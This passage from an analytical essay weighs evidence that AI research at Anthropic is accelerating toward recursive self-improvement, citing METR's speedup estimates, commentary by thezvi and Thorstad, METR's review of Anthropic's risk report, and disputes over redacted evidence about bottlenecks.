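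Faster research creates a feedback loop only if it produces models that increase the pace again. A laboratory that buys a better microscope, for example, may work faster from then on without speeding up any further. One year of data is too little to show a feedback loop. Shortly before METR's estimate, Anthropic's own documents had given lower ones, of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times for Claude Haiku 5.5. The three estimates don't show that the pace was rising. METR explained that its figure was higher than the one for Haiku because it included newer, unreleased models, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include all three numbers.

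The commentator thezvi is more alarmed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. Thorstad's complaint about Chalmers applies here too, because a high growth rate at one time is weak evidence that the growth will last. But thezvi also points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos, the pace hadn't changed. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and outsiders normally can't see those.

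METR mentions several problems with its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look fast. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. Kinniment and colleagues, also at METR, reported later in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

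Even when a threshold is defined by effect, people can disagree about whether it has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's Cotra went further, saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration itself seemed to have been crossed.

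Evidence about bottlenecks would help most in judging Thorstad's case. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including, according to thezvi, the analysis of bottlenecks. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. He said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.
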